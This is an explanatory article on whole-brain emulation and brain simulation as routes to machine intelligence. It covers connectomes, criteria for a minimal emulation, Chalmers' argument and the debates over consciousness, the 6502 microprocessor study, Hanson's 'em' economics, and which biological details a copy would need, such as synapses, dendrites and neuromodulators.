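# Whole-Brain Emulation and Brain Simulation as Routes to Machine Intelligence

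## What is whole-brain emulation, and how does it differ from brain simulation?

Whole-brain emulation would mean copying a particular brain into a computer closely enough that the copy works as the original does. Popular writing often calls it "uploading". Brain simulation is the wider practice of running computer models of nervous tissue, at any level of detail, whether or not they are based on a particular brain. Such models already exist for worms, fish, flies and mice, and whether any of them counts as an emulation depends on how strictly one defines the term.

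Most of the vocabulary comes from two documents. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, described the basic procedure as scanning one brain's structure in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed progress in five species and tried to turn the definitions into criteria that a reader could check a model against.

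### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

Neurons are the cells that carry a brain's signals. A typical neuron has a cell body, branches that collect incoming signals, and one long fibre, the axon, that passes signals on. The neuron keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, pores in the membrane open, charged atoms rush through, and an electrical pulse called a spike travels down the axon. A spike lasts about a millisecond and is all or nothing, so a stronger input generally produces more spikes rather than bigger ones.

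The axon ends at synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences another. At most synapses, the arriving spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which pushes the next neuron either towards firing a spike or away from it. Some neurons are also connected by gap junctions, which let current flow directly between them. Synapses strengthen and weaken with use. Neuroscientists call this plasticity, and most think memory depends on it. Slower chemical signals called neuromodulators (dopamine is the best known) change the behaviour of many neurons at once, often over seconds to hours.

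A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. It resembles a circuit diagram with many of the component values missing. Electron microscopes, which have produced nearly all existing connectomes, show where the synapses are but, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, reveal very little about the molecules that determine how strong a synapse is or how readily a neuron fires.

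Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies their report, give these neuron counts for the five species:

| Animal | Neurons (approximate) | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*), adult | 300 | – |
| Zebrafish larva, 5–7 days old | 100,000 | 330 |
| Fruit fly, adult | 140,000 | 1.4 |
| Mouse, adult | 70 million | 500 |
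| Human, adult | 86 billion | 1,200 |

The rows do not all count the same thing. The worm's figure covers its whole body, and only about half of those neurons are in the head. Other sources, including the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain*, put the figure at 302. The fly's figure covers only the brain, which is estimated to have 130,000 to 140,000 neurons. A male fly has about 166,000 when the nerve cord, which does roughly the job of a spinal cord, is included. The zebrafish figure is for a larva, because larvae are transparent and small. An adult has about 10 million neurons.

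Neuron counts also understate the jump from insects to mammals, because mammalian neurons have more connections. The website's synapse and neuron totals work out to about 20 synapses per neuron for the worm and about 360 for the fly. In one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, software detected 523 million synapses among roughly 120,000 neurons, or more than 4,000 per neuron.

### The same outputs or the same causes

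The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator lets someone play an old console game on a modern laptop by reproducing the console's processor and memory step by step, so that the original game runs unchanged. A programmer could instead write a new game that looks identical on the screen. That would be a simulation in the strict sense, because it produces the same outward results by other means.

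Sandberg and Bostrom put this in mathematical form. Suppose that a system has an internal state x, which changes from one moment to the next by a rule f that also takes in the current input I, and that a function g turns the state into an output O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

Suppose a second system has state X, rule F and output function G. It simulates the first system if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first system if it does this and F is the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Relabelling is allowed because a neuron holds its state as a voltage, while a computer holds it as a number in memory. This difference doesn't matter as long as each state of one system corresponds to exactly one state of the other and the two change in step.

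A copy of a system's mechanism can handle inputs that a record of its outputs doesn't cover. For example, a table listing every sum of two numbers up to 100 gives the same answers as a pocket calculator for those sums, but it has no entry for 101 plus 7. A copy of the calculator's circuit gets that sum right because it adds the same way the original does.

Taken strictly, the definition is too demanding for brains. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference between the original and the copy can grow until they behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, in which the copy's errors stay smaller than the noise already present in the brain. Such a copy would behave in a way the original could have, but need not match what the original actually does.

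Zanichelli and colleagues adopt this framework and add that an emulation reproduces internal causes "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". A console emulator copies the processor's operations but ignores the electrons in its circuits. A brain emulation must also leave out detail below some level, which could be that of whole neurons, the pores in their membranes or single molecules. A model is therefore an emulation only relative to a level, so two researchers can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether to call it an emulation.

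Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap supposes that a builder could copy the brain's causal workings without understanding what they achieve. The builder would need a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change one another from moment to moment, but would not need to know why a given piece of cortex is organised as it is. Similarly, a mechanic could copy a watch gear by gear without a theory of timekeeping. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that some understanding is still necessary, because someone has to decide which parts matter and recognise when the copy is going wrong.

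Neuroscientists mostly use "brain simulation" for any computer model of nervous tissue, including emulations. The term takes on the narrower sense of matching outputs only when it is contrasted with "emulation". In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 project, applies the narrower sense to large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, and describes them as successful "brain simulation models". He told the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, much the same in May 2026. This follows from the narrower definition but stretches the ordinary meaning, since a language model contains no model of nervous tissue.

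### A language model trained on a diary

The 2025 report illustrates the distinction with a thought experiment. A language model trained on one person's diary learns the statistical patterns of the text, and can then write new entries in the author's style and repeat the author's views convincingly. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that, if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make up a plausible answer. A true emulation would retrieve the stored memory, or report that there is none.

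The argument rests on how little information a diary holds. Many different brains could have written the same pages, so the pages aren't enough to identify the one that did. More text rules out some of these brains, and Schons notes that imitation improves with more data. But even a lifetime of writing records only the brain's output on the occasions when its owner wrote something down. The imitation may be excellent for questions close to those occasions, but it has less evidence to draw on as questions get further from them.

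People also fabricate memories, and a good emulation would reproduce the original person's false memories along with the true ones. A fluent wrong answer therefore doesn't by itself show that a system is a language model rather than an emulation. An emulation should make the same errors that person would make, and a diary contains little information about what those errors would be.

### What a minimal brain emulation must contain

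The "same internal causes" criterion is hard to check in practice, so the 2025 report sets a less demanding standard, the minimal brain emulation. The report defines seven biological dimensions, each ranging from pure simulation to full biological detail. Zanichelli and colleagues list the requirements for a minimal brain emulation on their website, and these include five of the seven dimensions.

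| Dimension | Pure simulation | Minimal brain emulation | Most detailed end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Random or artificial connections | Accurate connectome, down to synapses | Complete connectome with verified synapses |
| Neurons included | A small circuit | Approximately all in the brain | Roughly the whole body's |
| Cell types | One | A diversity of types | Diverse types, possibly with non-neuronal cells |
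| Neuron model | Unspecified | At least point neurons | Neurons divided into compartments |
| Timing | None, or only "before" and "after" | The timescale of spikes | Microseconds or faster |
| Plasticity | None | Not required | Connections grow and disappear |
| Neuromodulation | None | Not required | Several interacting systems with feedback |

A point neuron treats the cell as a single unit with no internal shape. In the most common version, it adds up its inputs, slowly leaks the total away, and fires and resets when the total crosses a threshold. A compartment model divides the cell into many small pieces, each with its own voltage, so an input's effect can depend on where it arrives. The timing requirement rules out models that track only average firing rates over hundreds of milliseconds. This requirement does not fit the worm well, because researchers think that only a few of its neurons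 spike and that many others signal with smoothly varying voltages.

Because plasticity is not on the required list, a model could qualify as a minimal emulation and never form a new memory. This hardly matters for a fruit fly model meant to reproduce a feeding reflex, but it would be a severe disability for a copy of a person. Schons sets a much stricter standard for what he calls a biologically faithful emulation, which requires compartment models, growing and disappearing connections, interacting neuromodulators, non-neuronal cells and a virtual body. Anyone assessing a claim that a team has "emulated" a brain therefore needs to know which standard the team had in mind.

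The word "whole" also needs a threshold. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the biological brain, but their website requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The choice of threshold can change whether a model qualifies. A well-known fruit fly model from 2024 includes a little over 127,000 neurons. If the fly brain has 140,000 neurons, that is just under 91%, which meets the first threshold but not the second. If it has 130,000, the model includes nearly 98% and meets the neuron requirement of both. BAAIWorm, a detailed worm model from the same year, includes 136 of 300 neurons and meets neither threshold.

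Both thresholds count every neuron equally, though neurons are not interchangeable. Ten per cent of a human brain is 8.6 billion neurons, more than in 120 mouse brains, and a model could still pass without the neurons that control breathing or hold memories. The 90% rule is only a convention for using a word consistently.

Meeting all the criteria makes a model a candidate for emulation but does not show that it is accurate. A model could include every neuron and synapse but have the wrong strength for most of the synapses. It would then meet the criteria but behave nothing like the animal. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, measured by how well a model's predictions match the biological original. They also set out a separate scale for a model's outputs, which covers the complexity of its behaviour, how much of an individual's personality it shows, whether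 it can handle situations outside its data, and whether it learns over seconds, days or years. A model can be high on one scale and low on the other. For example, the diary-trained language model does quite well on personality but includes no biology.

### Record, map, run

Building an emulation takes three kinds of work. First, researchers record neurons in a living animal, using either electrodes or calcium imaging, which films cells that glow when calcium enters them. They may also switch some neurons on or off to see what those neurons cause. Second, after the animal dies, they preserve its brain chemically, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, image every slice and trace each neuron from one slice to the next. Third, they build the model, adjust it until its activity resembles the recordings, and connect it to a real or simulated body that senses and acts. The 2008 roadmap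 instead divided the work into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and simulating the result, and had no separate category for recording a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues treat recording as an equal part of the work because nobody can yet reliably infer what a neuron does from its structure alone. Ideally the recordings and the brain images come from the same animal, but such paired datasets are exceptionally rare.

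### Three neighbouring approaches

Several other kinds of research use the vocabulary of emulation but skip part of this work. Large-scale simulations put most of the effort into running the model. Instead of one individual's wiring, they use rules estimated from many animals for how often, and how strongly, cells of one type connect to cells of another. One 2020 model covers about 52,000 neurons of mouse visual cortex. Its builders inferred the connections from various datasets, then tuned them until the firing resembled recordings from live mice. Neuroscientists can learn a good deal from it about visual cortex in general, but it isn't a copy of any particular mouse's brain.

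Functional digital twins are machine-learning models that predict a brain's next activity from its previous activity. They are built from recordings of the brain, without a map of its wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one trained on about 1.4 hours of calcium imaging from a single zebrafish larva, covering some 70,000 neurons. Although the data come from inside the brain, the model's internal connections do not correspond to the fish's synapses. Other researchers use "digital twin" differently. The framework that the University of Warwick describes would include a good deal of the brain's structure, combining detailed microscopy of small regions, statistical maps of cell types and whole-brain scans of one person.

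Brain-inspired AI uses principles from brains without copying any particular brain. Most current AI is based on artificial neural networks, which consist of simple units joined by connections whose strengths are set by training. The idea grew out of early models of neurons. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a Glance* (2025), a summary of the report, compares such AI to cut glass, which sparkles like a diamond but has a different structure.

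| Approach | What it copies | What it does not copy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-brain emulation | One brain's neurons, wiring and activity, at a chosen level of detail | Anything below that level |
| Large-scale simulation | Typical cell types, connection statistics and firing patterns | Any individual's wiring |
| Functional digital twin | Patterns of activity in recordings | The wiring and cell biology that produced them |
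| Brain-inspired AI | General principles, such as learning by changing connection strengths | Any particular brain's structure or activity |

Actual models often fit more than one of these rows. BAAIWorm takes its wiring from the worm's connectome, as an emulation would, but no one has measured the strengths of most of the worm's synapses. Its builders used an optimisation procedure to find strengths that reproduced recorded activity, which is closer to how a functional twin works. Many different sets of strengths might fit the same recordings, so a good fit does not guarantee that the model's strengths match the worm's.

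## Why might copying a brain produce machine intelligence?

Human brains produce human-level intelligence, so an accurate working copy of one should too. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned this thought into a formal argument: the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate that machine, and the emulation would be an artificial intelligence of at least human level. Spelling out what "able to emulate" involves gives a longer version:

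1. Brains produce intelligent behaviour through physical processes.
2. A computer can calculate those processes accurately enough.
3. Researchers can measure whatever the calculation needs to know about a brain.
4. Engineers can build a computer powerful enough to run it.
5. A machine running the calculation would behave about as intelligently as a person.

The argument's main attraction is that nobody would have to know how intelligence works to copy a brain. Nick Bostrom covers the practical steps in the second chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Katja Grace's 2014 summary of the chapter, lists the same three steps as the 2008 roadmap: scanning, interpretation and simulation.

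Chalmers takes "before long" in the conclusion to mean within centuries, and he allows that disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention could stop the work.

### Is thought computable?

Someone could reject the argument by holding that a nonphysical mind steers the brain. Chalmers is a milder dualist, who thinks consciousness is something beyond the physical facts. But he sees little evidence of nonphysical influences on behaviour that a machine couldn't reproduce, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

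Even if the brain is physical, emulation works only if a computer can calculate what the brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom rely here on the physical Church–Turing thesis, the thesis that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical system can compute. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows fixed rules one step at a time and never runs out of memory. If the thesis is true, a suitable program exists, but it might need more time or memory than any real computer could offer.

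The best-known argument that thought isn't computable comes from the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. It starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Gödel showed that for any consistent set of rules, F, that a computer could apply and that is rich enough for basic arithmetic, one can write an arithmetical sentence, G, that amounts to "F cannot prove G". If F proved G, F would contradict itself, so a consistent F can't prove G, which makes G true.

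Suppose that F can prove everything a particular mathematician could ever prove. She can follow the reasoning above and see that G is true, but F can't prove G, so the supposition is false. The same reasoning applies to any other F, so Lucas and Penrose conclude that no computer program can match a human mathematician. Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff later proposed that a quantum process inside neurons provides what programs lack.

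Most scholars reject the argument. The usual reply is that the mathematician has shown only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, she would have to know that F is consistent. But F here is a complete description of her own reasoning, which is probably far too complicated for her to check. People also contradict themselves, and Gödel's theorem covers only consistent systems.

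Chalmers also replies that Penrose accepts that the brain is a mechanism, so engineers could in principle build a machine that exploits the same quantum processes. This reply defends the possibility of artificial intelligence in general, but it makes emulation much less appealing, because software on an ordinary computer wouldn't be enough. The copy would need hardware that nobody knows how to design.

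Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, objects that analogue processes and noise may matter to how a brain works, so a digital copy would diverge from the original. The weaker standard that Sandberg and Bostrom propose already allows for this. Divergence is a problem for anyone hoping to live on as the copy, but much less of a problem for machine intelligence, since a copy of a physicist could behave differently from the original and still be able to do physics.

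A harder problem is deciding how much physics to leave out. No computer could follow every atom in a brain, so the builder needs a scale below which the fine detail averages out or can be summarized simply. Sandberg and Bostrom call the existence of such a scale "scale separation." It lets physicists predict how a laser's light grows and decays without tracking individual atoms. Turbulent fluids lack it, so predicting their large-scale flow requires simulating the small-scale flow too. An essay in The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, also raises the question of which physical properties of the brain a simulation could omit.

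Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if brains were like turbulence, where details at every scale affect the whole. They cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron could influence an animal's decision about what it had sensed. This is a reason to be cautious about models that lump neurons together, but it doesn't show that individual molecules matter.

### What the builders would have to measure and run

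Whether the measurements are possible also depends on the choice of scale. Sandberg and Bostrom note that an emulation at the quantum level might run into fundamental limits on scanning, however powerful the computer. No known law of physics forbids a scan at the level of cells and synapses, but current instruments fall well short of what an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no method yet records single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

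Machine intelligence may not require copying a particular person's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an individual emulation, which keeps most of one person's memories and skills, from a "species generic" one, which has the full human range of behaviour and capacity to learn. The measurements for a generic emulation would be somewhat easier, because typical values could replace missing individual ones. But it might need years of upbringing and schooling before it was useful, because it would not start with any person's education.

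The fourth premise, about computing power, depends on the same choice. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations on large computer clusters have approached the size of a human brain, but only with simplified neurons. An emulation would also need a body. In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) regards that as a minor obstacle compared with copying the brain, though he is sceptical of emulation on other grounds.

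### Acting intelligently and being conscious

The last premise is about behaviour, since Chalmers stipulates that, for this argument, intelligence means what a system does and would do, whether or not it has any inner experience. AI forecasters often use a similar standard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence mainly as the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. An emulation that could do this work would meet the definition even if it had no inner experience.

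Whether an emulation would feel anything is a separate dispute. John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is never enough to produce understanding. He imagined himself in a locked room, using an English rulebook to answer notes written in Chinese. The people outside get fluent replies, but he doesn't understand a word. Critics suggested a program that simulated a Chinese speaker's neurons. Searle then replaced the rulebook with a network of water pipes, with valves for synapses, and claimed that neither the man turning the valves nor the pipes would understand Chinese. On his view, an emulation could answer every question as the original person would and still have no mind.

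The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory leads to a similar conclusion. It ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another as a single whole. Neurons affect one another through enormous numbers of direct connections. In a conventional computer, processors fetch numbers from memory, and the physical layout stays the same whether the computer is simulating a brain or the weather. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch have argued that even a perfect brain simulation on such a computer would have almost no consciousness. A machine whose physical circuits were connected like a brain's might have a great deal.

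Functionalists disagree with both. They hold that a mental state depends on the causal role it plays, so silicon can support one as well as neurons can. Chalmers defends a version of this view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to every input exactly as the old neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness is missing at the end, it either vanished suddenly or faded gradually. Sudden disappearance would mean that replacing one neuron, or a small part of one, ended a full mental life. Gradual fading would produce people who sincerely described vivid colours while barely experiencing colour. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe and infers that consciousness would survive the whole process.

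The argument is only as strong as one's confidence that people can't be that wrong about their own experience. Tononi could also accept that consciousness survives when chips with the same physical connections replace neurons, but say that it disappears when the whole network moves onto a shared processor. The emulation would behave the same before and after the move, so watching it wouldn't reveal who was right.

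Mandelbaum argues that consciousness might matter for behaviour. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an upload without feelings might have no desires, and then it would have no reason to work. But if the copy reproduces how every neuron responds to its inputs, the signals that would have moved the original's hands will move the copy's hands too, with or without feelings. For the copy to sit idle when the original would have worked, some of its neurons would have to respond differently. Mandelbaum's worry is stronger against a copy of the wiring alone, because the wiring leaves out neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin, which help to drive motivation. Such a machine might well be useless, but because it lacked neuromodulators rather than feelings.

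### A test case for copying without understanding

The idea of copying a brain without understanding it has a precedent in electronics. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) examines the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers such as the Apple I. A nearly identical chip, the 6507, ran the Atari video game console. A group of enthusiasts called Visual6502 had already copied the 6502 in much the way that researchers hope to copy brains. They dissolved its casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and used software and human labour to trace the connections between its 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. They then built a simulator that tracks the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and it runs *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

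Jonas and Kording treated the three games as the chip's behaviours and tested whether standard neuroscience methods would explain how it worked. They had a large advantage over neuroscientists who study brains, because they could collect complete data from the simulator (about 1.5 gigabytes per second of running time) and interfere with any part of the chip. They also knew the right answer, because how processors work is standard undergraduate material.

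They first considered the chip's wiring. An earlier analysis had sorted the transistors into types by their connections, much as neuroscientists sort cells. Some of these groups corresponded to real functions, such as storing a value. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups fell far short of explaining how it computes.

Next they disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Losing some of the others stopped just one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of addition, that one game happened to need and the others didn't, but a neuroscientist who got this result from an animal might conclude that some of them were specific to *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording also tried several ways of analysing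 the chip's activity, which found interesting patterns but missed the organisation that an engineer would describe, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to be added or stored.

A complete copy of a machine can work even when common methods of analysis fail to explain it. This supports the claim that copying and understanding are separate achievements. Jonas and Kording point out that they could not have done their study without the wiring diagram.

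The precedent doesn't show that the same approach would work on a brain. Visual6502 required no theory of *Donkey Kong*, but it did require an exact model of what a transistor does. A transistor has three terminals and responds to the same input in the same way every time. The human brain has hundreds of types of neurons, which are far more complicated and respond partly at random. A wiring diagram doesn't show how each neuron turns inputs into outputs, so even if a brain may be copied without a theory of how the whole works, copying it would still require a very good theory of its parts.

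The study also gives a reason to worry that a faulty brain emulation would be hard to repair. If an emulation produced something like a seizure instead of thought, its builders would need to find the faulty parts, possibly with the same methods that found *Donkey Kong* transistors. The study doesn't prove that these methods will always fail, however. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, though they add that isolating a single function in a brain is extremely difficult.

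### What a working emulation would add

One human-level emulation running at human speed would be worth about as much as one more person, and it would probably cost far more. The economic interest comes from its owners' ability to train it once and copy the trained version, and to save its state, pause it and restart it. They could also run it faster or slower than a biological brain, within the limits of the hardware.

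The economist Robin Hanson, who took part in the Oxford workshop behind the 2008 roadmap, built a detailed scenario on these possibilities in *The Age of Em* (2016). "Em" is his word for an emulated person. In his scenario, companies make vast numbers of copies of a few very productive people, and competition between the copies pushes wages down towards the cost of running them. He assumes that an em's running cost rises roughly in proportion to its speed over a wide range of speeds, so a fixed computing budget can pay for many slow copies or a few fast ones.

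For example, suppose a budget can run 1,000 emulations at human speed. With *n* copies at *s* times human speed, *n* × *s* = 1,000. Suppose also that a research project needs 1,000 years of one person's work. Ten of those years are spent on steps that must happen in order, because each depends on the result of the last, and the other 990 divide evenly among the copies. The project then takes 10/*s* + 990/(*n* × *s*) calendar years.

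| Copies | Speed (human = 1) | Steps in order | Work that divides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 100 years | 0.99 years | 101 years |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 years | 0.99 years | 11 years |
| 100 | 10 | 1 year | 0.99 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 1,000 | 4 days | 0.99 years | 1 year |

The budget supports the same amount of thinking in every row. Fewer, faster copies finish sooner because less of the budget goes unused while one copy works through the steps that can't be shared. Going from 1,000 copies to 100 saves nine years, but going from 100 to one saves only about one more. The single copy would also have to live through 1,000 years of its own time, and no one knows whether a human mind could stay sane or productive for that long.

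The table leaves out the time that physical processes take. If the project included a two-year drug trial, every total would go up by two years. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience the trial as a 2,000-year wait, unless someone paused it.

The benefits of editing an emulation are less certain. Chalmers notes that beyond a certain point, making an emulation more accurate won't make it more intelligent. Exceeding human intelligence would require changing the emulation or using it to find another method. Trial and error would be far easier than with a living brain. An experimenter could alter the dopamine system in one copy, test the result and return to the saved version if it failed. If emulations are conscious, though, this would mean experimenting on people. Larger improvements, such as better memory without damage to other abilities, would probably require an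 understanding of the brain that the builders didn't need to make the copy.

### The rival bet on a few principles

Unlike whole-brain emulation, brain-inspired AI is based on the assumption that a few of the brain's principles are enough for intelligence and most of its biological detail is irrelevant. Sandberg and Bostrom's ranking of brain models is useful for comparing the two approaches. It runs from high-level descriptions of information processing down to quantum interactions between molecules. Models near the top need less computing power and data, but their builders must understand much more about what the brain is computing. Builders of models near the bottom need less theory but huge quantities of simple facts.

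In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had an advantage because its goal was well defined, whereas AI researchers had no clear measure of how far they were from success. That advantage looks smaller now. Developers of artificial neural networks combined a few ideas from neuroscience with a lot of engineering that had little to do with brains, and produced today's language models. These models already do a wide range of intellectual work, but nobody has emulated a human brain.

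Whether copying the brain is a better approach than designing a machine from principles depends on where human intelligence comes from. If most of it comes from a general learning method applied to a lot of experience, most of the work of emulation would go into reproducing biology that contributes little to thinking. If it depends on hundreds of specialised mechanisms that evolution added over time, a short list of principles would miss many of them, while a good copy would include them even if nobody had noticed them. The success of language models favours the first possibility, but these models learn from far more text than any person reads, so human brains may still contain something important that the models lack.

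Both bets can use the same data, because a detailed map of a brain might also reveal principles worth borrowing. However, someone would have to find those principles in the map, and Jonas and Kording had great trouble with that kind of analysis. Their results are therefore more discouraging for people who hope to extract the brain's principles from large datasets than for people who only want to copy a brain.

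## Which biological details would a copy have to include?

Even someone copying a brain, rather than borrowing its principles, has to leave out some details, and nobody yet knows which ones matter. Zanichelli and colleagues list gap junctions, particular proteins, neuromodulators and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) among the features whose importance neuroscientists don't understand well. That makes it hard to decide which data to collect first.

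### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom arranged the options in eleven levels, adapting a scheme that John Fiala introduced at their 2007 workshop in Oxford.

| Level | Name | What a model at this level represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and the operations on it, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions and the species' typical connections between them |
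| 3 | Analog network population | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the changing state of each synapse |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Membrane channels, voltages and currents in each part of a cell |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and how active each gene is |
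| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together into larger structures |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those structures sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | The positions and random behaviour of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

From level 4 down, each level includes everything in the level above it. Suppose two signals reach a neuron at the same moment. A level 3 model shows only that the neuron's average activity rose, while a level 4 model also gives the time of each spike. A level 5 model adds where on the cell each signal arrives, because two signals on one branch can have a different effect from the same two on separate branches. A level 6 model can show a synapse running short of neurotransmitter, and a level 7 model can show the cell making new proteins afterwards. Models at the remaining levels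 represent the molecules themselves.

The level of detail determines almost every technical requirement, including how finely a microscope must resolve the tissue, which molecules researchers must identify, how many numbers the computer must store and how short its time steps must be. *Jaxley*, a paper about software for training detailed neuron models, describes a network that recognises handwritten digits, with 784 simplified input neurons, 64 neurons with realistic shapes and 10 simplified output neurons. Training it meant setting about 51,000 synapse strengths and another 55,000 values for the channels in the neurons' membranes. With point neurons, the same network would have needed the same 51,000 strengths but only a few values for each of its 858 neurons.

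An informal poll at the Oxford workshop put the necessary detail somewhere between levels 4 and 6, though two participants were more hopeful about abstract models and two suggested that some elements from levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first. Fiala thought that a model would need at least level 4 to capture what is specific to one individual, and probably level 6 or deeper to capture everything the cell's chemistry contributes. These were educated guesses by a small group almost twenty years ago. Sandberg and Bostrom also expected that the first emulations might need more detail than later ones, because their builders would not yet have learned what they could safely remove. Different parts of the brain might also need different levels.

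### Synapses and gap junctions

A synapse has a strength, a speed and a sign, which is whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. The sign depends on the receiving neuron's receptors as well as on the neurotransmitter. Acetylcholine, for example, excites many neurons. But *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports that when a worm neuron called SAADL, which releases acetylcholine, was stimulated, a neuron called OLLR became less active. OLLR's cell type has an acetylcholine receptor that lets in chloride, which usually inhibits neurons.

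Even the transmitter and receptor together don't always show whether a connection excites or inhibits. The worm's AFD neuron can inhibit its neighbour AIY with glutamate, yet it excites AIY because it also sends a second chemical signal. Some mammalian neurons likewise release both excitatory and inhibitory transmitters. A model that treats an inhibitory connection as excitatory will activate neurons that the real connection would suppress.

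Gap junctions avoid the problem of receptors because they pass current directly between neurons, which tends to bring the two neurons' voltages closer together. Electron microscopes often don't show them clearly enough to map, so a connectome can omit them. Fruit flies with a mutation in *shaking-B*, a gene for a gap-junction protein, fail to make the escape jump that other flies make when the light suddenly changes. A fly model without gap junctions could therefore have every chemical synapse right and still fail to reproduce this reflex.

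### Dendrites

A point neuron has no dendrites, the branches that collect a real neuron's inputs. Several inputs on one branch can set off a local electrical response larger than the sum of their separate effects. Much of this effect depends on NMDA receptors, which respond fully to glutamate only when the membrane around them is already partly excited.

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how complex a単single neuron's response to its inputs is. They took a detailed compartment model of a large neuron from the fifth layer of the cortex, fed it many patterns of synaptic input and recorded when it spiked. They trained artificial neural networks to predict those spikes from the same inputs, to the millisecond. The networks needed between five and eight layers to imitate the neuron. After the researchers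 removed the NMDA receptors from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

This is a good reason to doubt that a point neuron can replace such a cell, but it doesn't establish what an emulation needs. The networks imitated a computer model of a neuron, so the study provides no evidence about the effect of anything that model left out. A neuron may also be capable of more than its circuit uses. The result is encouraging in one respect, because an emulation might be able to replace a slow compartment model with a trained network that gives the same outputs, though someone would first need an accurate compartment model to train it on.

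### Signals outside the wiring

Neuromodulators can change what a circuit does without changing its wiring. The standard example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a small group of neurons that drives the muscles of a crab's stomach. Neuromodulators there strengthen some connections or select a subset of them, so the same neurons can form different working circuits at different times. A model without neuromodulators could have the right wiring for all of these circuits but no way to switch between them.

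Neuropeptides are small protein-like molecules that often act as neuromodulators. Neurons can release them away from synapses, and the molecules then drift to any nearby cell with a suitable receptor. Randi and colleagues tested how well a worm's wiring predicts the flow of signals through its head, and found that neuropeptides can also excite other neurons directly within seconds.

Researchers engineered worms so that purple light could activate their neurons and calcium imaging could record the responses. They held each worm still under a microscope, activated one neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes, and filmed the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, the other neuron responded to the activated one reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

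A signal can reach a neuron by many routes, so counting the synapses between two neurons doesn't give a fair prediction of how one affects the other. The researchers therefore ran a simulation using the connectome's wiring, standard assumptions about timing, and gene activity to estimate each connection's sign (excitatory or inhibitory). Neurons that responded strongly in the simulation tended to respond more in the worms, but the overall agreement was poor, with an R² below zero. An R² of 1 is a perfect match, and a negative score is worse than predicting the average response for every pair. Many pairs with a direct synapse showed no functional connection. Fitting the strengths and signs to the measurements improved the match, but it remained poor as long as the simulation was limited to the connections in the wiring diagram.

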